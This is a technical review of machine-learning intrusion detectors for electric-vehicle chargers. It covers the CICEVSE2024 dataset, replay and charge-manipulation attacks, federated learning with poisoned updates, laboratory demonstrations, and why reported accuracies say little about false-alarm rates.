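The researchers tested the design on CICEVSE2024, a public dataset recorded in a laboratory with one real charger and one emulated on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. All the host and power data came from the Raspberry Pi. A wattmeter measured the power supplied to it, which the dataset gives in milliwatts. The power results therefore concern the electronics of an emulated charger, which use far less power than a charging car.

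| | Host events | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 12,499 | 115,298 |
| Classes, including normal | 16 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 70.3% |
| Macro-averaged precision | 85.3% | 73.8% |
| Macro-averaged recall | 85.6% | 71.4% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 85.3% | 70.6% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class with 10 examples therefore counts as much as one with 10,000, whereas accuracy depends mostly on the largest classes.

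Suppose a test has 950 normal events and 50 scans. The detector catches 25 of the scans and mislabels 25 normal events as scans. It is right 950 times out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 95%. The F1 score is 97% for normal events but only 50% for scans, which gives a macro-averaged F1 of 74%.

The host model's scores differ for the same reason. Normal activity, cryptojacking and backdoors made up most of the data, and the model's F1 score for each rounded to 100%. It did much worse on some of the rarer scans, scoring 47% on scans that identify software versions, 59% on vulnerability scans and 63% on stealthy port scans.

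The macro-averaged score probably understates how well the host model would work as a simple alarm. The near-perfect score for normal activity suggests that the model mostly confused one attack with another, and a mislabeled scan still raises an alarm. However, normal activity is such a large class that a few missed scans would barely affect its score, so the model may have missed some of the rarer attacks completely.

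### The hybrid detector's power results

Power use was a much weaker signal. The model's recall was 2% for stealthy port scans and 31% for vulnerability scans, presumably because scanning a charger hardly changes how much power its computer uses. It did better on cryptojacking, with an F1 score of 94%, and on backdoors, with 92%, but the host model identified both almost perfectly.

The power model was therefore useful mainly for detecting forged readings, on which it had an F1 score of 96%. Joglekar and colleagues made these readings by raising or lowering the power by 20% in stretches of normal data, rather than by recording an attack. They changed the current in proportion, so every forged reading still satisfied P = V × I and the model could not detect the forgeries by checking that equation.

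A 20% shift is probably easy to recognise in this dataset because important power measurements varied very little, as the researchers noted. A charging car's power draw changes much more, for example when the battery is nearly full. The study did not test smaller forgeries, and the model trained on the same kind of 20% shift that it later had to detect.

The power model also labelled about 8% of normal readings as attacks. The wattmeter took about one reading a second, so one charger would produce almost 7,000 false alarms a day unless the operator grouped them. Since an alarm from either model is enough to flag an attack, the host model could not cancel these errors, even though it performed well.

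Joglekar and colleagues report a combined accuracy of 83.5% for the part at the charger. This is the average of the two models' separate accuracies, 96.6% and 70.3%, so it doesn't measure how well the models work together. They could not test the whole design on the same events because the normal network traffic came from the other charger and the power data had unreliable timestamps.

### Autoencoders and replayed readings

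Both models in the hybrid detector are supervised classifiers. Bean and Manias describe a study that used the same dataset to test an autoencoder, a model that flags data it cannot rebuild accurately. The autoencoder had some success with host events but performed poorly on the power data.

*Methodology for Detecting Energy Anomalies due to Multi-Replay Attacks* (Mitikiri, Srinivas and Pal, 2025) uses an autoencoder to look for replayed readings. In a replay attack, someone replaces current readings with genuine ones from another time, for example to make a busy charger look idle. Each value is normal on its own, so a check for values outside the usual range finds nothing. However, the values may be in the wrong order, or the readings from one charging port may no longer fit with those from the others.

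Their detector works in four steps:

1. The autoencoder learns to rebuild normal sequences of readings from several charging ports.
2. It rebuilds a new sequence, and the detector subtracts the result from the actual readings.
3. The detector compares the errors in a short window with their usual average and spread.
4. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The third step uses the Mahalanobis distance. For a single measurement, the anomaly score is

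score = ((e − μ) / σ)²

where e is the error, μ is the average error and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the average is 0.5 amperes and the standard deviation is also 0.5, an error of 1 ampere scores 1 and an error of 3 amperes scores 25. With several ports, the formula also takes into account which errors normally rise and fall together.

The detector was 99.64% accurate, but all the data came from a simulated charging site, and Mitikiri and colleagues tuned the threshold on a tenth of the data. An attacker who replayed a whole evening of readings from every port would also leave fewer inconsistencies to find. If the meter includes the time in each signed reading, the management system can reject old readings without machine learning.

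### Telling a driver's change from an attacker's

At many workplaces and public car parks, drivers enter how much energy they need and when they will leave, and the operator uses these requests to schedule charging. An attacker who alters them can shift load to a busy hour without sending the charger an invalid command. Jahangir, Lakshminarayana and Poor described this type of attack in a 2024 journal paper, *Charge Manipulation Attacks Against Smart Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*.

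Drivers also change their own requests, so a detector that flags every change would raise false alarms. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark that treats these changes as normal, using 1,213 real charging sessions from the California Institute of Technology. In 45 of those sessions, drivers changed the requested energy or departure time, for a total of 51 changes. One driver raised the request from 28.6 to 42.9 kWh and moved the departure from 11:47 to 12:09.

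The researchers then simulated six types of attack designed to increase or concentrate charging between 16:00 and 21:00. Three make a single change each, either raising the requested energy, moving the departure earlier or delaying the start. The other three combine a higher energy request with an earlier departure, a later start or both. An ordinary attack alters one session five minutes after it begins, while a coordinated attack alters many active sessions at once.

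Chen and colleagues compared 22 families of models. They trained the models without the simulated attacks, but used some of those attacks to choose the best one. One part of the chosen model evaluates the current request, and another evaluates how the request changed.

The first part uses five numbers: the energy requested, the length of the stay, the average power these imply, and how far the start and departure are from the evening peak at 18:30. In one session, the driver asked for 38.87 kWh between 14:29 and 22:29, an average of 4.86 kW over eight hours. During training, an autoencoder learns how the numbers normally relate by hiding some at random and filling them in from the others.

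A one-class support vector machine then draws a boundary around normal requests, based on the autoencoder's errors and its compressed version of each request. To decide which side of the boundary a new request is on, it compares the request with selected training examples:

similarity = e^(−γ × distance²)

Similarity is 1 for identical requests and falls towards 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by γ. The boundary can follow an irregular shape, which is useful because both a short top-up at lunch and a full working day on the charger are normal. The further a request lies outside the boundary, the more suspicious it is.

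The second part uses another autoencoder and a Mahalanobis distance to compare each change with the changes real drivers made. The model then combines the two scores:

total score = request score + 0.15 × change score

The change score counts only if someone has changed the request. The alarm threshold is about 1.43, so a request with a score of 1.50 would raise an alarm on its own. But if the change looks typical of a driver and scores −0.6, the total falls to 1.41 and the detector accepts the request.

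The final test produced these results:

| Event | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks (1,505) | 1,060 | 445 |
| Drivers' first requests (243) | 12 | 231 |
| Drivers' later changes (9) | 0 | 9 |

Recall was 70.4% and the false-positive rate 4.8%. Precision was 98.9%, but only because the test had six times as many attacks as normal events. If one request in a thousand were an attack, precision would be about 1.5%.

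The test includes only nine changes by drivers, so it is also hard to tell how often the detector would reject them. These nine are the fairest comparison with the attacks, which all alter an existing request. The detector accepted all nine, but the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from 70% to 100%. In the earlier rounds of model selection, it accepted 41 of 42 such changes.

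Eight of the other models raised no false alarms in the test and still caught about 48% of the attacks. An operator who wants false alarms to affect fewer drivers might prefer one of them, though the test had only 252 normal events, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of around 1%.

The attacks may also be easier to catch than real ones, because the researchers did not adapt them to the detector. Kern considers attackers who use a generative neural network to find manipulated charging data that a detector accepts. *Silent Threats, Smart Shields*, a paper on such evasive attacks, reports 96% to 97% accuracy in simulations with real-world datasets, but accuracy alone does not show how many drivers its detector would wrongly flag.

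### Why small coordinated changes are hard to detect

The benchmark's detector caught 99% of the coordinated attacks that combined a higher energy request with a later start, with or without an earlier departure. It did worse when the coordinated attack only raised the energy, only brought the departure forward or combined these two changes. Chen and colleagues give the remaining length of the session as part of the reason. In the attack that only raises the energy, the typical increase is

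extra energy = 0.9 × 4.5 kW × hours until departure

Suppose a driver plugs in at 10:00, plans to leave at 18:00 and asks for 24 kWh, an average of 3 kW.

| Time of attack | Extra energy | New total request | Average over the whole stay | Charging power after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 32 kWh | 56 kWh | 7.0 kW | 7.05 kW |
| 17:30 | 2 kWh | 26 kWh | 3.25 kW | 7.05 kW |

Both attacks add about 4 kW to the load, because the late one has to deliver its extra energy in half an hour. But the detector uses the total energy and the average over the whole stay, and the 17:30 attack hardly changes either. If the attacker does the same to 1,000 cars, the load rises by about 4 MW while each request looks almost normal.

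The detector could use the power needed for the rest of the session as an additional measurement. This would make the late attack easier to spot, although some honest drivers also ask for more energy shortly before they leave.

### Oscillating load

An attacker who switches a single charger's load in time with the grid's oscillations should produce an obvious pattern in its power readings, as long as the charger takes them often enough. If the load rises and falls every four seconds and the charger sends one reading a minute, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the load looks constant. A detector needs more than two readings per cycle, so here they must be less than two seconds apart, and preferably closer.

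A detector at the charger can read the power many times a second without sending all the data to the management system. Sarieddine, Sayed and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Edge-based detection and localization of adversarial oscillatory load attacks*. They used charging data from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec to create normal and malicious examples on a test system, and combined power measurements with the chargers' event logs.

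The study's best model, a convolutional LSTM, detects short patterns and the order in which they occur, and its accuracy was 99.4%. The event logs help interpret these patterns. For example, a drop in power is normal just after the driver unplugs, but repeated drops while the car is still connected are suspicious.

Because each charger checks itself, the grid operator can trace the attack to its source. The method also works if the attacker uses chargers from several companies, none of which could observe the whole attack. However, the 99.4% figure applies to attacks that the researchers generated themselves, and they had no recordings of a real attack for comparison.

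The attacker could also make the pattern less obvious at each charger. With a four-second cycle, the attacker could divide the chargers into 15 groups and switch off a different group in each cycle, so that each charger stops only once a minute. One short interruption looks more like a fault than an attack. Producing the same swing in load would take 15 times as many chargers, but detecting the attack may require data from many chargers at once.

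### Comparing many chargers at once

Adding up the load of many chargers can reveal a change that is too small to notice in any single session. Suppose the load of each car normally differs from its forecast by about 5 kW, and these differences are independent. An attack that adds 4 kW is then within the normal variation of one car. With n cars, the variation of the total grows only with the square root of n:

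variation of the total = 5 kW × √n

For 1,000 cars this is about 158 kW, while the attack adds 4,000 kW, about 25 times as much. In practice, the differences are not fully independent, because a cheap night tariff, cold weather or the end of a football match can affect thousands of drivers in the same way. The detector has to forecast these shared changes, or it will flag them as attacks.

Hochschule Darmstadt's *Paper at DSN conference 2023* describes a detector that combines fixed rules with a load forecast to find attacks on the grid. Slides by the same research group from the security conference ACSAC (2023) describe a detector for individual charging sessions, which predicts the charging speed and then checks the result with both a classifier and an anomaly detector.

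*Attack Analysis and Detection* (2024), a later paper that became part of Kern's thesis, adds grid measurements. Its best version forecasts the charging load and passes the results to an isolation forest, a model that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits. In tests on real charging data with simulated attacks, combining charging and grid measurements made it possible to detect stealthy attacks that earlier work had not covered.

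Grid measurements are useful because an attacker who forges the chargers' readings usually can't change what the utility measures. But the operator and the utility are normally different companies, so they would have to share data quickly enough to act on it. Without the utility's data, an operator can compare only its own chargers, and could easily miss an attack that uses a small share of the load on each of several networks.

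The benchmark by Chen and colleagues scores each session separately. They have completed an extension that combines these scores with evidence from other sessions over a sliding time window, but are saving the details for another study.

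## Running detectors on chargers and edge servers

The data a detector can use depends on whether the operator runs it on each charger, on an edge server at the site or at the management system.

| | Charger | Site edge server | Management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data available | Its own programs, power readings and decrypted messages | Traffic and power of every charger at the site; message content only if it is unencrypted or the server has the keys | OCPP messages from every charger on the network |
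| Delay | Shortest; works offline | Short; works offline | Adds network delay; no new data during an outage |
| Memory | About half a megabyte on a simple microcontroller, more on larger chargers | Usually gigabytes | As much as the operator pays for |
| Data to send | Alarms only | Alarms or site summaries | Everything the detector uses |
| Privacy | No extra data leaves the charger | No extra data leaves the site | One system holds data on all drivers |
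| After a break-in | Attacker can silence the detector on one charger | Attacker can silence it for the site | Attacker may silence it for the whole network |

Some data is practical to analyse only at the charger. ISO 15118-20 requires TLS for every use (US Department of Energy presentation, 2021), so a detector outside the charger has to look for unusual patterns in encrypted traffic. Sending power readings elsewhere can also take up a lot of bandwidth. If a detector uses voltage, current and power readings taken ten times a second, at 4 bytes per value, one charger produces about 10 MB a day and 10,000 produce about 100 GB.

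A mobile connection often adds a delay of only a fraction of a second, which makes no difference to an alert that a person will read minutes later. An outage is more serious, because a detector at the management system then receives no data from the site, while one on the edge server can keep working.

A detector on a charger is the easiest to disable, and malicious firmware may make it keep reporting that everything is normal. An edge server is more valuable to an attacker, especially if it also sends power limits to the chargers. A detector at the management system is easier to protect because it can run on a separate server.

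These weaknesses are a good reason to run detectors in more than one place. Like Joglekar and colleagues, Asim and colleagues recommend pairing a detector at each charger with a central one.

### What fits on a small computer

Trained detectors can be very small. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) compares models of 4.7 to 39.9 KB for industrial and other connected devices, and cites 250 to 500 KB as a common limit for machine learning on tiny devices. However, the paper found that such models fail to generalise from one network to another.

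In *Empowering IoT Security*, Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller with about half a megabyte of working memory. The device sent sensor data over Wi-Fi while the researchers flooded it with traffic or intercepted its messages. A 26 KB neural network reached an F1 score of 96%. A decision tree was 99% accurate but needed more computing resources.

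The ESP32 could monitor only its own traffic, because listening to other devices would have interrupted its Wi-Fi connection. The researchers considered 24 hours of training data enough because the sensor behaved the same way every day. A charger would need more than one day of data, because its users differ between weekdays and weekends and its loads differ between summer and winter.

*CITADEL* (2026) reports a test of a wireless-jamming detector on similar hardware, an ESP32-C6 running at 160 MHz. The detector's first stage used less than 17 KiB of memory and made 105.8 decisions a second, or one about every 9.5 milliseconds.

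Other studies describe their models as suitable for small devices but measure them on much faster computers. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) trained a 0.60 MB model to imitate a 4.83 MB one. The paper describes the smaller model as small enough for microcontrollers but reports its speed on a cloud server. The model would not fit in the ESP32's working memory, although the device could read it from its slower flash storage.

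Yang (2026), in *A Multi-Objective AutoML-based Efficient Intrusion Detection System for EV Charging Networks*, searched automatically for a model that balances detection performance, speed and size. The chosen model uses 10 of the 85 traffic features and 150 shallow decision trees. Its weighted F1 score, in which larger classes count for more, was 99.937%, 0.007 percentage points below the best model in the comparison.

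| Model | Measured size or memory | Time per decision | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless jamming, first stage | Under 17 KiB | 9.5 ms | ESP32-C6 microcontroller |
| Charging network traffic, Yang's model | 2.52 MB | 0.0112 ms | Core i9 desktop with 64 GB of memory |

Yang's time is the 99th percentile, meaning 99% of decisions were at least that fast. The desktop represented a central server, so the result doesn't show how fast the model would run on a charger. But even on a processor a thousand times slower, a decision would take about 11 milliseconds.

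A detector can take far longer to collect data than to classify it. The OCPP detector by Dalamagkas and colleagues groups packets into flows of up to 120 seconds, and a flow's features are complete only when it ends. An alarm about a harmful command could therefore come two minutes late, but a sudden change in load affects the grid within seconds. Shorter flows would reduce the delay, but each would contain less information.

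### When normal behaviour changes

A detector can become less accurate after installation, even if nobody changes it, because new car models, tariffs and firmware can change what counts as normal behaviour. This is called drift. Drift can cause false alarms and hide attacks that resemble the new normal behaviour.

The operator can retrain the model from time to time or use online learning, in which the model updates itself as new data arrives. *Online Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Systems* (2025) tested online learning with an adaptive random forest of 20 decision trees, which vote on each flow and keep learning from new examples.

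The model processes each flow in three steps:

1. It predicts whether the flow is an attack.
2. It receives the true label and learns from it.
3. A drift detector called ADWIN checks whether the error rate has changed.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part, W1, with the newer part, W2. It signals drift when

|mean(W1) − mean(W2)| > ε

where ε is a threshold that allows for chance variation. If errors jumped from 1% to 20% after a firmware update, for example, ADWIN could discard the older results and the model could adapt to the new behaviour.

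The researchers ran about 1.2 million flows from the CICEVSE2024 dataset through the model on a desktop computer with a Core i7 processor. The model was 99.13% accurate at separating attacks from normal traffic and 98.40% accurate at identifying the type of attack. It processed about 270 flows a second, averaging 0.0037 seconds per flow, including learning. Checking for drift took 4 seconds of the 4,707-second run.

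The accuracy figure is much less impressive than it looks, because only 82 of the flows were normal. A program that called every flow an attack would have been more than 99.99% accurate. The model's precision would still have rounded to the reported 99.99% if it had wrongly flagged all 82 normal flows. The study therefore gives no useful estimate of how many false alarms an operator would get.

It also did not test real drift, because the researchers shuffled the flows beforehand, which removed any change over time. ADWIN still signalled drift 12 times, probably by chance or because the model's error rate changed as it learned. New vehicles or firmware could not have caused these signals.

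The biggest obstacle in service is obtaining the true labels. The researchers could correct the model after every prediction because they already knew which flows were attacks, but an operator does not. If an employee needed one minute to check each flow, labelling 1.2 million of them would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

Staff could label only the alarms they investigate, but the model would not learn from attacks it had missed. Drivers' complaints and repair reports could reveal some of those attacks, often days later. The model could also train on its own predictions, but that would reinforce its mistakes. An attacker could exploit this by changing a charger's behaviour a little each day until the model classified it as normal.

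A safer approach is to keep the model fixed while it is in service and review it when there are signs of drift. Without true labels, the operator can monitor the data itself, such as average charging power or messages per hour. A sudden change on the day of a planned firmware update probably has an innocent cause. Staff can then retrain the model separately and test it on old attacks and recent normal data before they install it.

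### Federated learning

A new site has little data of its own, and several operators may want to learn from each other's attacks without sharing records of where their customers charge. Federated learning lets them train one shared model while each site keeps its raw data. One round works as follows:

1. A central server sends the current model to each site.
2. Each site trains its copy on local data.
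3. Each site returns its updated weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its decisions.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model.
5. The server sends out this model, and the next round begins.

The usual method, FedAvg, takes an average that gives more influence to sites with more data. For three sites, the formula is

w = (n1 × w1 + n2 × w2 + n3 × w3) / (n1 + n2 + n3)

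where w1, w2 and w3 are the values of one weight after local training, and n1, n2 and n3 are the numbers of training examples.

| Site | Examples | Value of the weight | Share of the average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping centre | 6,000 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.12 |
| Office car park | 3,000 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Motorway stop | 1,000 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.08 |
| New shared value | | | | 0.35 |

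Chargers can run a detector without training it themselves. In the design described in *Fuse and Federate* (2025), each charger runs a detector that combines network traffic with events from its operating system. Edge servers at the charging sites train the shared model, and a cloud server combines their updates.

A single operator's management system already receives the OCPP messages from all its chargers, so training on those messages separately at each site adds little privacy. The benefit is greater when several operators cooperate, or when the training data would otherwise stay inside the charger. Keeping the raw records at the site does not guarantee privacy, because model updates can still reveal something about them.

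### The federated OCPP study

*Federated detection of open charge point protocol 1.6 cyberattacks* tested this approach on the four OCPP attacks described earlier. The dataset had 4,415 flows, divided equally among normal traffic and the four attacks. Three simulated participants each received an equal share and used 60% of it for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing.

For most methods, each participant trained a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons over 40 rounds. With about 50 inputs, a network of this size has roughly 40,000 weights, which take up about 160 KB. Sending them to and from each site in every round would transfer only about 13 MB per site in total.

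Dalamagkas and colleagues compared six ways of combining the updates. These are the results with the OCPPFlowMeter features:

| Method | How it combines the updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Takes the average | 99.21% |
| FedProx | Takes the average, but keeps local models closer to the shared one | 99.21% |
| FedTree | Trains decision trees instead of a neural network | 99.21% |
| FedAdam | Adapts the size of each change to recent updates | 99.14% |
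| FedYogi | Works like FedAdam, with tighter control of large changes | 99.07% |
| FedAdagrad | Adapts the size of each change to all past updates | 98.49% |
| Central training | Uses all the data in one place | 99.66% |

Federated training was nearly as accurate as central training. The three test sets together contained about 1,325 flows, so federated training's accuracy of 99.21% means about ten errors, compared with four or five for central training. Differences of one or two errors between methods are too small to show which is better.

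The accuracy reported for FedAdagrad is doubtful. The paper's table gives an accuracy of 98.49% and a false-positive rate of 4.05%, but its text gives 79.78% and 5.05%. The other results suggest that the false-positive rate is an average over all five classes. If the classes are equal in size, this average must be a quarter of the error rate. The figures in the text fit this rule, since a quarter of 20.22% is about 5.05%, but those in the table do not. FedAdagrad may therefore have performed much worse than the published accuracy range of 98.49% to 99.21% suggests.

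This kind of average also counts cases where the model confuses one attack with another. The 0.08% for central training may therefore not be the share of normal flows that the model wrongly flagged, so the earlier estimate of daily false alarms is only rough.

### Why different sites make training harder

The study made federated learning easier than it would be in practice. Its testbed had one site with real chargers and one with simulated chargers, but the three participants in the training did not correspond to these sites. Each participant had the same number of examples of every attack. Real sites would differ in their chargers and drivers, and most would have no recorded attacks.

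Suppose a simple detector flags any charging session longer than a learned limit. It learns a limit of one hour from data at a motorway stop and nine hours from data at an office car park. If both sites have the same amount of data, averaging gives the shared model a limit of five hours. That model would flag ordinary working days at the office and miss a suspicious four-hour session at the motorway stop. Real models have many more weights, but local training can make those weights diverge between sites in the same way.

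FedProx is designed for this problem. During local training, each site minimises

local error + (μ / 2) × ‖w − w_shared‖²

where the second term grows as the site's weights move away from the shared ones, and μ determines how strongly the method discourages this. In the OCPP study, FedProx and FedAvg had the same accuracy, which is unsurprising because the participants had such similar data. Sites can also share most of the model and train the last part locally, or operators can build separate models for groups of similar sites.

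### Harmful updates from a compromised site

The main objection to federated learning is that an attacker who controls one site can influence the detector at all the others. If the motorway stop in the three-site example sends 10 instead of 0.80, the shared value rises from 0.35 to 1.27. The attacker could also claim 91,000 training examples instead of 1,000, which would raise the site's share of the average from 10% to 91%.

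Such crude changes would probably ruin the model's accuracy, and staff would notice. A careful attacker would instead train the model to treat one attack as normal and otherwise work as before. Experiments with image classifiers have shown that one participant can create this kind of blind spot with little effect on overall accuracy.

*Robust averaging* limits the influence of extreme updates. One way is to take the median, or middle value, of the weights. The median of the poisoned set 0.20, 0.50 and 10 is 0.50, the same as for the honest set. This works only while most sites are honest, and a shared software flaw could let an attacker into many of them. The method may also ignore an honest site whose traffic is unusual, so it is least suitable for networks whose sites differ most.

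The server can also check updates before using them. It can reject unusually large changes, limit the number of examples a site may claim and test the new model on recorded attacks. But that test would miss a blind spot for an attack that isn't in the recordings. Some systems also protect privacy by encrypting the updates so that the server can recover only their sum, which prevents it from inspecting each one.

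Digital signatures protect the model on its way to the chargers. But as with signed meter readings, they do not prove that the content is trustworthy, because a hacked site can sign a harmful update with its own valid key.

In a staged rollout, the operator first installs a new model at a few sites, runs it alongside the old one and compares their alarms. This can catch a model that raises too many false alarms before it reaches every site, and it reduces the risk that a faulty update disables many devices. The comparison would probably not reveal that the new model misses a particular kind of attack, because the failure shows only when such an attack happens.

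These measures work better together, but the OCPP study did not test any of them against poisoned updates, and Dalamagkas and colleagues leave resistance to adversarial attacks to future work. The study's results are good evidence that honest participants with similar data can train a shared detector, but they do not support letting sites change a detector on other operators' chargers without further checks. An operator that can lawfully collect the data in one place may prefer central training because staff can inspect the examples directly, although an attacker could still insert false ones.

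### Software agents in Málaga

Researchers at the University of Málaga have built a system that puts a small monitoring program, or agent, in each charger (Alcaraz, Lopez and Garcia, 2026, *Situational Awareness for Trustworthy Charging Scenarios*). The agents monitor processor, memory and storage use, and connections to neighbouring chargers. Each agent first records normal behaviour, then uses an anomaly detector called Local Outlier Factor to check whether a new measurement is far from its nearest neighbours in the earlier data.

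The agent converts the result into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means normal. It then averages its score with any similar scores from neighbouring chargers. Suppose three chargers have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and the largest permitted difference is 0.30. The first two move to 0.925, while the third stays at 0.20. This averaging smooths out small random variations without hiding the suspicious charger. Another agent at the management system collects the scores to show which areas have problems.

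If an agent does not answer, the others give it a score of 0, so an attacker cannot avoid suspicion by switching it off. But an agent that loses its mobile connection also gets a 0. An attacker who fully controls a charger could make its agent keep reporting a score of 1. An agent installed on an already compromised charger would learn the attack as normal during its initial learning period.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the system on three virtual chargers running on one server. When they altered the program that reports meter readings on one charger, that charger's score fell sharply while the other two scores hardly changed. In another test, they shut down two chargers one after the other, and the remaining agents registered the loss. The tests show that the method can locate a problem, but two attacks on virtual chargers provide little evidence about false alarms on real networks. The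 researchers plan to test it in real settings.

### Tests at US national laboratories

US national laboratories have tested detectors on full-size equipment. *Electric Vehicle Secure Architecture Laboratory Demonstrations (EV SALaD)*, by Egner, Rohde and colleagues (2024), describes a 2023 demonstration with a 350 kW fast charger at Idaho National Laboratory. The team ran eight attacks and, where a defence was available, compared the results with and without it.

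Cerberus, a prototype on the charger, monitors messages for abnormal values and blocks harmful ones. In one attack, false internal messages made the display show a battery level of 254% and a charging power of 21,468 kW. Cerberus blocked these messages when it was active. It also blocked commands that would have repeatedly switched the power electronics off and on, or cut the power during a session.

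Another attack tried to turn off the cooling for the charging cable, but the cooling continued when Cerberus was active. When the team disabled most of the defences, the pump and fans stopped, but a separate control reduced the current according to the cable's temperature and kept the cable below 55 °C. This is strong evidence for having a simple physical safeguard that works even if the detector fails.

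The demonstration also included a learned detector from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which uses autoencoders to monitor communication over the charging cable. It detected an attack in which the team reached the charger's internal network through the cable and changed the display. The team had found the flaw shortly before the demonstration and had no time to add a way to block the attack. This one result shows that the detector can work on real equipment, but not how often it would raise false alarms.

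*Cybersecurity for Electric Vehicle Grid Integration* describes related work at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Researchers there emulate attacks on connected chargers and test the certificates that vehicles and chargers use to identify each other. The laboratory also lists an evaluation of protection under real operating conditions, but reports no detection results.

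There are no public field results for machine-learning intrusion detectors on chargers. The published tests use recorded data, virtual chargers or laboratory equipment, and none covers months of alarms from chargers that serve ordinary drivers. Operators may have such results but keep them private, partly because publishing them could help attackers.

The California transport department, Caltrans, is developing a tool that analyses usage data from its own chargers to find faults that ordinary monitoring misses, such as damaged connectors or blocked parking spaces. The tool does not look for intrusions, but an intrusion detector would have to distinguish attacks from these faults, because either could leave a charger suddenly without customers.

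## What the published test results show

No field results are public, so the evidence for these detectors comes mostly from laboratory recordings, and many research teams use the same one, CICEVSE2024. A survey by Bean and Manias lists 21 works on detecting attacks against charging equipment. Ten used CICEVSE2024, five simulated their own data, three used recordings of general internet or smart-device traffic, and three started from real charging data. Many report accuracies above 97%, but these figures are a poor guide to how often the detectors would raise false alarms, because CICEVSE2024 contains very little normal network traffic.

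### One charger and a Raspberry Pi

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC EV charger attack dataset 2024 (CICEVSE2024)* covers two laboratory setups, one with a real charger and one with a charger emulated on a Raspberry Pi. The real charger is a Level 2 (alternating-current) model that communicates with a remote management system over OCPP. The emulated charger has a local management system and an emulated vehicle. When the Raspberry Pi is labelled "charging", it is only exchanging messages with that vehicle. The researchers recorded network traffic on both setups. On the Raspberry Pi, they also recorded about 900 types of processor and operating-system events.

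The researchers ran 16 attacks, both while the equipment was idle and while it was charging. Fourteen came over the network, most of them floods or scans. The other two, cryptojacking and a backdoor, ran on the Raspberry Pi itself.

None of the 16 attacks changes a charging command. The network traffic is also encrypted, so a detector trained on it cannot learn what a normal OCPP command contains. Bean and Manias note that all the network attacks produce a lot of traffic, so packet counts and timing are enough to detect them. Even a perfect score on this dataset would not be evidence that a detector can recognise a load-altering attack sent through normal commands.

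### What 99.99% accuracy means

The network detector by Joglekar and colleagues misclassified five of 54,784 test flows, an accuracy of 99.99%. All five were attacks labeled as another type of attack, so the detector raised no false alarms. But only 82 of the real charger's 547,854 flows were normal, and eight of those were in the test set. If the detector had wrongly flagged all eight, its accuracy would still have been 99.98%.

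Eight correct decisions are weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of getting n independent normal flows right is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight flows, f is 31%, so a detector that wrongly flags almost one in three normal flows would still pass this test one time in 20.

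The real uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes that the flows are independent and typical of normal traffic. All 82 came from one charger in one laboratory, 68 of them while it was idle and 14 while it was charging. A random selection of eight would include, on average, only one or two from charging. Joglekar and colleagues warn readers to interpret the perfect separation with this imbalance in mind. They also analysed individual packets, partly because far more packets than flows were normal, but the 99.99% result comes from the flows.

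The same shortage affects the autoencoder that Bean and Manias trained on normal flows. It correctly accepted all 17 normal flows held out of training, but with so few flows, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 16%. Bean and Manias also chose the alarm threshold after plotting the model's errors on both the training and test flows, so the test was not fully independent.

### Seven real alarms among 2,400

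The charging-request detector by Chen and colleagues has more useful error figures, with a recall of 70.4% and a false-positive rate of 4.8%. At those rates, an operator using it on 50,000 charging requests a day, ten of them malicious, would on average catch about seven of the malicious requests and wrongly flag about 2,400 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 2,400 | 2,407 |
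| No alarm | 3 | 47,590 | 47,593 |
| Total | 10 | 49,990 | 50,000 |

Only about 0.3% of the alarms are real. If an employee needed one minute to check each alarm, finding the seven attacks would take 40 hours of work every day.

For half of all alarms to be real, there must be as many true alarms as false ones. If p is the share of requests that are malicious and r is the recall, this means

r × p = f × (1 − p)

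f = r × p / (1 − p) = 0.704 × 10 / 49,990 ≈ 0.00014

The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.014%, or seven false alarms a day. That is about 1/340 of its measured rate.

Showing that a detector is this good requires a large test. If it makes no errors, the number of normal events needed for 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f ≈ 21,000

One false alarm during the test would raise the number to about 34,000. The table shows what smaller tests can establish if they produce no false alarms.

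| Normal events in the test | Highest false-positive rate not ruled out | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 15,600 |
| 17 | 16% | 8,100 |
| 252 | 1.2% | 590 |
| 21,000 | 0.014% | 7 |

Chen and colleagues had 252 normal events in their final test and 1,264 in the whole dataset. An operator with 50,000 requests a day would collect 21,000 in less than half a day, but one morning's data would not include a cold spell, a holiday weekend or next year's car models. Requests from the same driver or site also tend to resemble each other and provide less evidence than the same number of independent events, so 21,000 is a minimum.

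The required number also depends on how common attacks are. With one malicious request a day instead of ten, the false-positive rate would have to be ten times lower, and the test would need about 213,000 normal events without an error. Operators do not know the true rate of attacks, but on most networks it is probably much lower than ten a day.

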